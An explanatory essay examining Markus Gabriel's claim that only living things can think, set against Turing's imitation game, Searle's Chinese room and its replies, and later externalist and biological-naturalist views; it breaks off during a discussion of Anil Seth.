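# Markus Gabriel on the Turing Test, Searle's Chinese Room and Machine Understanding

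## What did Turing and Searle argue, and where does Gabriel come in?

Markus Gabriel is a German philosopher who argues that computers do not think, because only living things think. Two earlier papers still shape how philosophers discuss whether a machine could think. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging a machine by how well it holds a conversation. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a machine could converse perfectly and still understand nothing. Gabriel shares Searle's doubts about computers but gives a different argument, which is hard to assess without knowing Turing's and Searle's.

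### Turing's imitation game

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph, because answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

Turing's imitation game starts with three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. They exchange typed messages so that voices give nothing away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can claim to be telling it too. Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Later in the paper, a man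 takes the woman's part. In the version now called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges text with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart, and gender plays no part.

Because the questions and answers are typed, appearance and physical strength don't affect the result. Turing saw no more reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover almost any other subject. His examples ask for a sonnet (the witness declines, saying they never could write poetry), a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes thirty seconds to add the numbers and gets an answer that is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would give it away.

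A machine might also think very differently from us and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays well. Losing proves little, since a machine that loses might still think, so the dispute is about what playing well would prove.

Turing expected that by about the year 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Language models have since met this standard. Turing offered the figure as an engineering forecast, not as the point at which thinking begins. He considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Oddly, though he had just refused to settle the question by poll, he also predicted that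 by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

Of the objections Turing discussed, the one about consciousness matters most for Gabriel. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. This is solipsism, the position that one can be certain of no mind but one's own. Instead of arguing about it forever, he wrote, people observe "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also imagined an oral examination of the machine that wrote the sonnet. The examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's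 day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that most people who press the objection about consciousness would give it up and accept the test if a machine could answer like this.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against someone who wants to know what thinking is rather than how we detect it. The polite convention that other people think also rests on more than what they say. Searle observed that we credit apes and dogs with minds both because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are, with eyes, a nose and skin. With a computer at the far end of a wire, we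 have only its behaviour to go on. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

### Searle's Chinese room

By the late 1970s some programs could answer questions about simple stories, including one built by Roger Schank's group at Yale that stored background information about restaurants. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for their view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

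Searle's test was to imagine doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room, and he knows English but no Chinese, so Chinese characters are squiggles to him. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first purely by shape. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back in response. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The English rules are the program. After a while, he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

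Searle adds a comparison with English. The same people also pass him English stories and questions, and from outside his answers look equally good in both languages. He knows that his English answers are about hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which squiggle goes with which. He is running the program for Chinese without understanding any Chinese. A computer running it has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Since his answers would pass the Turing test, passing the test can't be enough for understanding.

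Searle's set-up resembles Turing's own account of the digital computer as a machine that does what a human clerk can do with a book of rules and an unlimited supply of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea back to 1948, when Turing described a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves.

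In 1990 Searle restated the argument as a short derivation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out. The derivation relies on a distinction between syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what the symbols mean).

1. Programs are syntactic.
2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts have content.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
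4. Therefore programs neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The first two premises are close to definitions. The argument depends mainly on the third, which the Chinese Room is meant to support. Most of the debate has therefore been about whether one man's failure to understand Chinese can justify so general a claim.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still has no idea which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also thought the reply would attribute minds to far too many things,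 since a stomach can be described as processing information too.

Searle's memorising answer is weaker than he thought, because it assumes that if a person does not understand something, then nothing inside that person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rejoinder from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that modules in our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers can't solve them. Another philosopher, David Cole, asks what would happen if the people outside wrote "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would express a history and opinions that were not Searle's, so if anyone in there understood Chinese, it would be somebody other than Searle. Searle needed the man's ignorance to show that nothing in there understands Chinese, and it doesn't show that. Defenders of the systems reply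 still have to give a reason to think that something in there does.

The robot reply starts from a larger concession, that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is because it has never come across one. But if the computer were inside a robot that used a camera and limbs to see, walk about, hammer nails and eat, its symbols might get their meaning from its dealings with the things they stand for. Searle again puts himself inside. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he knows nothing about cameras or motors and still only matches shapes. This answer has the same weakness as the memorising answer, because Searle infers what the robot lacks from what the man inside it lacks.

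Searle's better point, which he made almost in passing, is that anyone who gives the robot reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. Someone who believes that a robot could understand the word "hamburger" because it has seen and handled hamburgers may well be right, but is no longer defending strong AI as Searle defined it.

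### What Searle did not deny

Strong AI is a version of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, or rule-governed processing of symbols or data. When you add up a restaurant bill, for example, applying the rules of addition to the digits gives the right total, whether you use a pencil or a phone. Computationalists hold that following the conversation at the table is the same sort of process, only far more complicated.

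Functionalism is the broader view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays between inputs, other states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a mental state to a doorstop, which can be a brick, a wedge of wood or a heavy dictionary, as long as it holds the door. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes you wince, worry and pull your hand away. Nerve cells play that role in humans, but something else might play it in a Martian. Computationalism is the form of functionalism in which these roles are steps in a computation.

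Searle rejected both, but he did not rule out thinking machines, as readers often assume. He wrote that a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines ourselves. A man-made machine could think too, he argued, if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, perhaps with a different chemistry from ours. He compared the question of whether another chemistry could work to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which is a matter for investigation. He denied only that a system could understand solely because it runs the right program.

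Searle's own position, biological naturalism, is that brains cause minds through their biological powers and that only something with equivalent powers could have a mind. The interview series Closer to Truth quotes two comparisons he used in later years. Flying doesn't require feathers, but it does require enough power to overcome gravity, and a perfect computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

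Neither comparison identifies which powers of the brain matter, and Searle could not say. A computer is a physical object with causal powers of its own, apart from the program it runs. The Chinese Room argument concludes only that the program would not supply the right powers, so it leaves open whether some hardware might have them.

### Gabriel's answer

Gabriel is stricter about which hardware could think. He has held the chair of Epistemology and Modern Philosophy at the University of Bonn since 2009 and directs two research centres there, according to the Center for Life Ethics' *Markus Gabriel*, a short biography on the university's website. *Der Sinn des Denkens* (Gabriel, 2018), published in English in 2020 as *The Meaning of Thought*, completed a trilogy for general readers that began with *Warum es die Welt nicht gibt* ("Why the World Does Not Exist") and *Ich ist nicht Gehirn* ("I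 Is Not Brain"). In it, Gabriel answers Turing's original question by saying that computers ultimately think no more than the file folders of paper bureaucracy do. He describes programs as data management systems that people use to solve problems. He argues that thinking is a sense, like sight or hearing, and that the words we use for it refer to something biological, a thesis he calls biological externalism. One section of the book discusses whether computers know Chinese.

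Gabriel's 2021 chapter, *Could a Robot be Conscious?*, is shorter and more technical. He says the shortest answer to the title question is "No" and then argues for it. The Center for Science and Thought's *Publikationsliste*, a list of work from one of his Bonn centres, includes a February 2025 lecture that presents *The Meaning of Thought* as groundwork for a philosophy of AI. It also includes a new book, *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence", 2026), on how AI might improve us morally. His tone has warmed since the chapter. Klaus Lüber reports in a July 2026 profile, *Does the world even exist?*, that Gabriel now considers language models capable of emotional intelligence.

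## What does Gabriel take from Searle's Chinese room?

Gabriel accepts Searle's conclusion that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. His publisher lists Searle, along with Plato and Kant, among the philosophers who help him make his case in *Der Sinn des Denkens*. But Gabriel begins with what thinking is, rather than with what a program lacks, as Searle did. His first chapter is about thinking as a sense, and the Chinese room doesn't come up until the second.

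### Thinking as a sense

In a radio conversation, Entitled Opinions' *Thought and Perception with Markus Gabriel* (2022), Gabriel said that a sense is a fallible way of being in touch with a reality. Sight puts us in touch with colours and hearing with sounds, and both can mislead us. Thinking puts us in touch with thoughts, and we make mistakes there too, even in pure mathematics. By "thoughts" he means what people think, for example that seven is a prime number, not the events in their heads when they think it.

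Plato and Aristotle considered calling thinking a sense but decided against it because thinking combines the other senses, as when you realise that the person you see is the one you hear. Gabriel replies that thinking could still be a sense, one that takes in the others. He also argues that thinking puts us in contact with numbers, justice and the infinite, while our eyes and ears are limited to our surroundings.

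Gabriel rejects the idea that the world stimulates our nerve endings and the brain then computes a picture of it inside the skull. In *En torno a la inteligencia artificial*, a volume of lectures he gave in Argentina in 2019, he argues that this idea undermines itself. Scientists learnt about brains by looking at them. If they had only ever seen pictures made by their own brains, they would have no grounds for believing in brains either. He prefers to compare the brain to a television set, which receives a game show but doesn't produce it.

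This argument works against people who think we perceive only inner pictures, but a computationalist needn't hold that view. The brain might stay in touch with real things by computing, just as a phone picks up a real call by computing. A television set is also a machine, which makes it an awkward comparison for someone who denies that machines can think. The claim that thinking is a sense doesn't by itself limit thinking to living things. For that, Gabriel needs biological externalism, his separate thesis about what the word "thinking" refers to.

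Óscar Díaz Rodríguez (2020), reviewing the Spanish edition in *Gabriel, Markus, El sentido del pensamiento*, worries instead that Gabriel never quite explains what thoughts are. Gabriel defines thinking as grasping thoughts and says that thoughts are immaterial, but this tells us very little if "immaterial" only means "not material".

Gabriel also claims that human intelligence is itself artificial. We can explain the moon's orbit or a sandstorm without mentioning anyone's idea of what a human being is, but we can't explain human thinking that way. Over thousands of years people have shaped how they think through ritual, art, writing and economic life, so in that sense they have produced their own intelligence. Gabriel can reconcile this with the claim that thinking is a natural sense nobody can build, provided that biology supplies the capacity and culture trains it, as happens with taste.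 As Díaz Rodríguez notes, a coffee expert and a novice don't taste the same flavour. But if human intelligence is artificial too, Gabriel's objection to computers has to be that they aren't alive, not that somebody made them.

### Maps, photographs and an ant

The second chapter opens with the difference between a map and its territory. Gabriel writes that a simulation of thinking is not thinking, just as a Michelin map of France is not France. Searle made the same point with his example of a simulated rainstorm. Gabriel adds an explanation of what models omit and why. A model of traffic in Buenos Aires leaves out what the drivers are listening to and how many of them smoke, because including such details would make it useless. In his lectures, Gabriel quotes Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire where cartographers made a map as large as the empire, and later generations abandoned the map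 to the weather.

Logic, he argues, is a model of this kind. It prescribes how to get from true premises to true conclusions, but doesn't describe what happens when people think. Computer science inherited this way of building models, and Turing's abstract machine is one of them. Anyone who says that human thinking is just what such a machine does therefore mistakes the model for what it models. Gabriel's example is the game Connect Four. A player who moves first and knows the solution, which dates from the 1980s, can win without thinking much because other people have already done the thinking.

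But some models are also examples of what they model. A calculator that models addition actually adds. Computationalists believe that thinking is like addition, while their opponents believe it is more like France, since a map of France is not a country. The map illustrates Gabriel's side of the dispute but can't settle it. Gabriel is reluctant to accept even that computers play chess. In a passage that Díaz Rodríguez quotes, he says that people who believe they do have reduced chess to a functional role and forgotten that it is a human activity, with its clubs and conversations. He told Entitled Opinions that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays neither. This is consistent, but it leaves open what AlphaZero is doing when it beats someone.

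After the map, Gabriel gives two more examples of things that seem to be about something else. In "Can computers speak Chinese?", the man in Searle's room hands out sentences about hamburgers, but only the people outside, who can read them, know that. In the next section, "Photos don't remember Crete", a holiday photograph looks like the beach and was produced by light from it, but only the person looking at the photograph remembers being there. The photograph has the kind of link to the world that the robot reply required and the room lacked, yet it remembers nothing. Still, it is a photograph of Crete and not of Corfu because of where the light came from. The example shows that a causal link isn't enough for memory, but the link may still help determine what a picture or a word is about.

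The American philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the ant in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had depicted Churchill, since it had never seen him and had no intention of drawing him. He thought the same would be true if the trail happened to spell out Churchill's name. The trail looks like Churchill but, unlike the photograph, has no link to the person it resembles, and a likeness alone doesn't make it a picture of anyone.

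Putnam applied the ant example to Turing's game. He argued that two machines that could only exchange sentences might go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared, so we have no more reason to think that their talk of apples refers to apples than that the ant drew Churchill. This argument supports Searle's conclusion better than the Chinese room does, because it doesn't depend on what the man in the room fails to notice. But it is also more vulnerable to the robot reply. If the machines fail to refer to apples because they have no connection with them, a robot that picks and sorts apples might have the right connection, and Gabriel needs a further argument to rule that out.

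### The case against functionalism

Gabriel calls functionalism a religion in one of the chapter's headings. In the next two, he says that thinking is not a cigarette machine and that the soul is not a heap of beer cans. Vending machines are a common way to explain functionalism. If a packet of cigarettes costs two coins, then after the first coin the machine is in a state in which one more coin will release a packet. That is all there is to being in that state, whether the machine uses a lever or a chip. For a functionalist, a pain differs only in having a much longer list of causes and effects. Searle mocked this idea in the 1980s by arguing that, if only the program matters, a contraption of old beer cans powered by windmills would have a mind as soon as it ran the right program.

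In his 2021 chapter, Gabriel agrees with functionalists that the physical basis of consciousness varies between species, between individuals and within one individual over time. But he doesn't see this as a reason to think that lifeless matter could be conscious. He is right that variation among living things is evidence only about living things, but this also means it can't show that lifeless matter couldn't be conscious.

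The chapter on the Chinese room ends with a section on functionalism's "Achilles heel". In 2021 Gabriel traced the theory's "major weakness" to the fact that nobody knows the smallest set of brain processes that is enough for consciousness. If consciousness is a functional role, for all we know a galaxy cluster or a beach could play it. He thinks this is why some philosophers now take seriously the idea that consciousness is everywhere.

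Functionalists can fairly reply that they don't need to know the exact role to deny that a beach fills it, since beaches don't flinch or learn to avoid whatever damaged them. Gabriel's objection works only against a very loose functionalism, on which any system qualifies if we can describe it in terms of inputs and outputs.

Gabriel made a better argument in the radio conversation, where he asked what it takes to have a problem. AI researchers, he said, treat intelligence as the ability to solve a problem in a finite time. By that measure, his morning coffee routine is an algorithm, and a quicker system would be more intelligent at providing coffee. But nobody can solve a problem without having one. Animals have problems because they can die. A phone has none, just as it doesn't matter to a cigarette machine whether anyone smokes. Gabriel therefore told Entitled Opinions that AI products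 have "zero intelligence".

This identifies something that a list of inputs and outputs seems to leave out. A functionalist will reply that having a problem is just another functional role, and that a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low has a problem too. Gabriel would then have to explain why hunger is a need and a low battery isn't, and he needs his claims about life to do that.

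### Intelligence and human use

Gabriel also claims that no ordinary artefact, software included, has any intelligence outside a context of human use. Searle made a similar-sounding claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In the Chinese room argument he had taken it for granted that computers run programs, but he now argued that even this is true only relative to an observer. The voltage in a circuit is a physical fact, but people decide that it counts as a 1, much as they decide that a piece of paper counts as money. He thought that, with enough ingenuity, someone could find a pattern in the molecules of a wall that matched a word-processing program. He concluded that computation couldn't explain minds, because nothing could count as computation unless a mind already existed.

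Gabriel's claim is narrower, since he can accept that a computer goes on computing in an empty office, but not that it is intelligent. He is also more concerned with purposes than with interpretation. On his account, machines get their goals from people, whose own goals ultimately come from the need to stay alive.

This lets him avoid the usual reply to Searle, that a wall isn't really running a word processor because nothing you type will change what it does. But one of his own examples raises a different difficulty. He told Entitled Opinions that an autonomous weapon lying around in Siberia is "just stuff", and that the danger lies in the people who use it. Yet if its owners died and left it switched on, it might still distinguish a person from a tree, and fire. Gabriel may be right that the weapon wants nothing, and its purpose did come from people, but it doesn't follow that its abilities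 exist only while someone is using it.

### The systems reply

The systems reply says that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man in it doesn't. Gabriel can't easily dismiss this reply, because he reasons in much the same way about people. He argues that the whole human being thinks, not the brain or a clump of nerve cells. He therefore can't infer that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that one part of it doesn't, so Searle's argument from the man in the room is of little use to him.

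His texts do allow a different answer, which is that the room is the wrong kind of whole because it isn't a living thing and nothing is at stake for it. It may be able to answer a question about what it had for breakfast, for example, but it has never needed to eat. Whatever intelligence there is in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the rules and the people who read the results, just as Gabriel says that all the intelligence in AI research is in the researchers.

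This answer is harder to defend when Searle memorises the rules and leaves the room. The whole system is then inside a living man, so Gabriel can't object that it isn't alive. He could still say that the memorised rules are a tool the man uses, like a phrasebook. That fits Gabriel's claim about human use, but it assumes that the rules don't amount to a second thinker, which defenders of the systems reply dispute.

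### Zero per cent, and the middle

In the introduction to *Der Sinn des Denkens*, Gabriel describes two camps. One expects machines to take over, and he mentions warnings from Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. The other considers this humbug and thinks our digital surroundings are about as intelligent as our shoes. He puts Searle in the second camp, as someone who puts the chance of computers ever becoming conscious at exactly "zero per cent". Gabriel then says that the truth surely lies somewhere in the middle. In his 2019 lectures, he lists Searle and Mark Zuckerberg among those he accuses of playing down the digital revolution.

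Gabriel seems to deny that computers think rather than take a middle position. He compares computers with file folders two pages before the remark about shoes. Later in the introduction he denies that they have consciousness and concludes that there can be no real artificial intelligence in the usual sense. In his 2021 chapter he concedes that a conscious robot involves no obvious contradiction, but he calls this an "extremely weak" possibility and argues that nobody could make one entirely out of lifeless matter. Searle's 1980 paper was more permissive because it left the choice of material open.

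Gabriel's middle position is about what digital technology will do to us. He doesn't think the future will look like the *Terminator* films or that faster computers will end hunger. He takes cyberattacks, surveillance and the energy used by every click seriously, and he thinks AI is dangerous because people believe it is intelligent when it isn't. Searle could have agreed with all of this and kept his estimate at zero.

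## Why does Gabriel say that only living things can think, and does the argument hold?

Gabriel's main argument is that the words "thinking" and "consciousness" refer to something that goes on in living beings and that we don't yet fully understand, much as "water" referred to a liquid long before anyone knew any chemistry. If he is right, whether a robot thinks depends on whether the same thing goes on in it, not on how well it talks.

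### What "water" refers to

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world, not only on what its speakers know or have in mind. Gabriel says, for example, that he can use the word "fermion" competently, although he would probably talk nonsense in a conversation with nuclear physicists.

The standard example is water. When Thales and Aristotle talked about the water in the Aegean, they were talking about H2O, although nobody in ancient Greece could have thought of it as H2O. Aristotle could reasonably have believed that water consisted of tiny geometrical solids, as Plato suggested. He would still have been wrong, because what his word referred to depended on what was in the sea.

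In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and whose people call it "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H2O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry and everyone has the same things in mind. Their liquid would not be water, even if it quenched our thirst just as well. Gabriel wants to make much the same claim about a machine that answers questions just as a thinking person would.

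### From water to thinking

Biological externalism is Gabriel's view that words such as "thinking" and "consciousness" refer to processes that necessarily have biological preconditions. Put in order, his argument is:

1. People have always used these words for what goes on in themselves and other animals.
2. What the words refer to depends on what really goes on in those beings, whatever anyone believes about it.
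3. What goes on in them has biological preconditions, and has them essentially, just as water is essentially H2O.
4. Therefore nothing made entirely of inanimate matter is conscious.
5. What isn't conscious doesn't think, so no computer made entirely of inanimate matter thinks.

The word "essentially" in the third step is the problem. Gabriel is right that functionalists agree that human and animal minds have a biological basis, but they don't agree that every possible mind must have one. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes that every conscious being we know of is also within a billion kilometres of the Earth's surface, yet nobody concludes that being near the Earth is part of what consciousness is.

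Gabriel can reply that being alive is a much better candidate for something thinking requires than being near the Earth. He describes consciousness as part of an animal's adaptation to its surroundings, and evolution has shaped what each species can see and feel. This is a good reason to investigate whether life is essential to thinking. But chemists had to find out what water was made of before anyone could say it was essentially H2O, and nobody has done the equivalent for thinking. Gabriel himself says we don't know which natural kinds, if any, go with consciousness. By a natural kind he means something that is what it is regardless of our beliefs about it, such as an electron.

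### Thinking might turn out to be a function

Even a successful investigation might not give Gabriel the result he wants. Something is water because of its composition, but it might think because of how it is organised. In 1967 Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, and he offered this as an empirical hypothesis comparable to the discovery that water is H2O. If the hypothesis were true of thinking, semantic externalism would count against Gabriel. The word "thinking" would refer to a certain organisation, and a machine with that organisation would think, even though the people who first used the word had only seen animals think.

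Gabriel's best reply is that functionalists have no better evidence than he does. Every thinker we know of has both a biology and a functional organisation, so we can't tell from the known cases which of the two matters. Christian de Weerd (2026), in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes an apparent stalemate of this kind between people who think consciousness requires biology and people who think the right computations are enough. But a stalemate wouldn't support Gabriel's conclusion that computers don't think.

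"Thinking" also may not be enough like "water" for the comparison to work. Gabriel says that some mental words don't name natural kinds, because what they describe depends partly on how we see ourselves. His example is a man who wrongly believes he is a talented tango dancer. The belief changes how he behaves and how other people treat him, whereas no belief about an electron changes the electron. In Edge's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Gabriel warns that calling ourselves "conscious" doesn't guarantee that anything in biology corresponds exactly to the word.

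He can still argue that people need working nervous systems in healthy bodies before they can have any view of themselves, mistaken or not. That may well be true of people, but the comparison with water was supposed to show that it is true of anything that thinks.

### "Could not" or "no reason to believe"?

Gabriel calls a possibility "extremely weak" if nothing we know supports it and we have no reason to think it contradictory. He puts conscious robots in this category. He thinks it is no more rational to believe that an existing robot is conscious than to believe that the Milky Way or a sandstorm in the Atacama Desert is.

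When Gabriel says that conscious robots are only extremely weakly possible, he gives us a reason not to believe in them now, but he doesn't show that there couldn't be any. His own example of an extremely weak possibility is the idea, in ancient Greece, that two gases could combine to make water. The idea wasn't contradictory and it was true, but nothing that anyone knew at the time supported it.

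Gabriel needs the third step of his argument to show that a computer could not think. The water example helps him by showing that something can seem possible when it isn't. Aristotle might have thought that water could turn out to be made of geometrical solids, but if water is essentially H2O, it never could have been. In the same way, a thinking computer may seem possible only because we don't know what thinking is. Being able to imagine one without contradiction is therefore weak evidence that anyone could build one, though it is no evidence that they couldn't.

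The claim that nothing we know supports the possibility is also debatable. One leading theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other processes. Schwitzgebel reports that the theory's main advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. He also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, a quarter of whom expected conscious AI within ten years.

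Gabriel can answer that theories based on human brains tell us little about cars unless we already assume functionalism. Schwitzgebel largely agrees, since he thinks it would be a huge leap to apply even a theory that worked for every animal on Earth to AI. But the comparison with a sandstorm still seems too strong, because no serious theory of consciousness lists changes that would make a sandstorm conscious.

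### Swampman and lab-grown brain tissue

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. His body dissolves, and by coincidence the tree's molecules form an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and writes articles in his name. Davidson doubted that Swampman would mean anything by its words, because it had never learnt them.

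Gabriel and the cosmologist George Ellis go further and argue that Swampman is physically impossible. They hold that an organism controls what its parts do, and that its evolutionary history and adaptation to its surroundings are essential to its existence. They think a random arrangement of the same molecules would not be alive for any length of time.

If all of Swampman's molecules were in the right places and moving in the right ways, its heart ought to beat, just as a fire started by lightning burns like one started with a match. Gabriel can reply that he uses the Swampman story to illustrate how organisms work, not to prove it, and that copying where the molecules are doesn't by itself copy what they are doing. But this rules out only a copy that forms by accident, not one that engineers build deliberately. Gabriel even considers that people might one day replicate human organisms, and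 says only that the people and their equipment would then be part of the causal explanation.

Brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, are a harder case for Gabriel because they are alive. He concedes that biological externalism doesn't rule out a conscious robot controlled by an organoid, but he suspects that such a robot is biologically impossible. As far as he knows, no brain tissue outside an organism has come close to having a mind. Tissue without sense organs couldn't perceive anything, and it would have at most a tiny fraction of our mental states.

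De Weerd separates two claims that people often conflate: that a conscious system must be alive, and that it must have certain biological properties, such as a metabolism, which an artificial system might have without being alive. Gabriel's biological externalism supports only the claim about biological properties. To conclude that a conscious system must be a whole living organism, he relies on the fact that we have found consciousness only in living organisms.

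In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) also connects consciousness with life, but he considers organoids an open test case, since consciousness might be biological without requiring a body. Gabriel is stricter. He says that any robot running conscious software would need biological hardware embedded in something that played the role of an organism, though he doesn't say that this would be enough.

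### Where Gabriel departs from Searle

Searle argued from syntax, so he left open whether a computer's hardware might have a mind for some reason other than its program. Gabriel argues from reference, and his conclusion covers anything made entirely of lifeless matter, whatever program it runs, if any. His argument also doesn't depend on what the man in the Chinese room fails to understand, but he has to defend a much larger claim about what minds require.

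Gabriel and Searle also disagree about where meaning is. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle argued against Putnam that meanings are in the head. He even wrote that each of us is a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull. Gabriel calls the idea that we are brains in vats "utterly incoherent".

Gabriel distinguishes narrow from wide content. Narrow content concerns what happens inside the organism, such as a pain or the colours you see with your eyes closed. Wide content concerns things outside the organism. When you look at St Peter's Basilica, he says, the basilica can't be inside you, because it is bigger than you are. Seeing it involves the building, the animal looking at it and the surroundings they share.

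The robot reply threatens Gabriel's position more than Searle's. If content depends on contact with the world, as Gabriel holds, then a robot with a camera in St Peter's Square has at least some of what the Chinese room lacked. Gabriel has to say that this contact produces content only if an organism is involved, whereas Searle required only the brain's causal powers.

Suppose that engineers built a brain out of some lifeless material and gave it all the powers that let our brains cause pain. Searle would say that it could feel pain. If Gabriel said that it couldn't, because "pain" refers to something biological, that would settle only what the word refers to, not what the brain could feel. Similarly, the liquid on Putnam's planet isn't water, but you could still drown in it. Gabriel would do better to say that no lifeless material could have those powers. He may be right about that, but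 he can't show it with a theory of reference.

### Can a machine's words have content?

Other philosophers have used semantic externalism to reach a conclusion more favorable to machines. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network with about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question.

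Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. A dollar bill's value depends on what people do with it, so you can't find out what makes it valuable by examining its threads. They argue that the meaning of the score likewise depends on how people trained the system and what the bank uses it for.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings. An externalist might say that Jones sees a snake as a snake partly because his ancestors needed to spot snakes. No AI system has such ancestors, but Cappelen and Dever don't conclude that its outputs are meaningless. They want to identify which human features matter for content and which merely happen to be ours. Gabriel faces a similar question about whether biology matters for thought or merely happens to be a feature of human thinkers.

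Gabriel can accept much of this. Cappelen and Dever explicitly set aside consciousness and Searle's question about whether machines really think. A credit score can be about Lucie without the system thinking about her, just as a photograph can be of Crete. Their account of the score also relies on programmers and bankers, which fits Gabriel's view that machines get their purposes from people.

But Gabriel can't cite semantic externalism as a reason to deny that a machine's outputs mean anything. Cappelen and Dever have since gone well beyond saying that these outputs have content. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their 2025 claim that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires. That stronger claim needs a separate argument.

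### Thinking without consciousness

The last step of Gabriel's argument is that what isn't conscious doesn't think. In *Der Sinn des Denkens*, he writes that data-processing systems don't really think, because they have no consciousness. But we seem to do some thinking without being aware of it. For example, someone may give up on a crossword clue and then think of the answer an hour later while washing up.

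Seth agrees with Gabriel about the importance of life but doesn't take this step. He defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. An ant that learns its way home across a desert is arguably intelligent, whether or not it feels anything. Because intelligence is a matter of doing things, a good enough simulation of it may be intelligent, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Seth accepts that computers play a version of chess.

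Gabriel's best reply draws on his claim that thinking is a sense. A smoke detector reacts to smoke but doesn't smell it, because there is nobody there to smell it. Similarly, a computer might process the sentence "seven is a prime number" without grasping that seven is prime. For the crossword clue, he could borrow Searle's idea that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Unlike a computer, which can't become aware of anything, the person at the sink can become aware of the answer.

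Gabriel's view of thinking is coherent, but somebody who defines thinking by what it achieves has no reason to accept it. His own externalism also weakens his argument, because if we have to discover what "thinking" refers to, we also have to discover whether it always requires consciousness. He can't settle that in advance by describing thinking as a sense.

### A better case for biology

Seth offers an explanation of why life might matter, which Gabriel's argument from reference lacks. He starts from the theory that we perceive by predicting. The brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects wrong guesses. It does the same with signals from inside the body, such as from the heart and gut, but mainly to keep the body's condition within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks that emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, come from this regulation.

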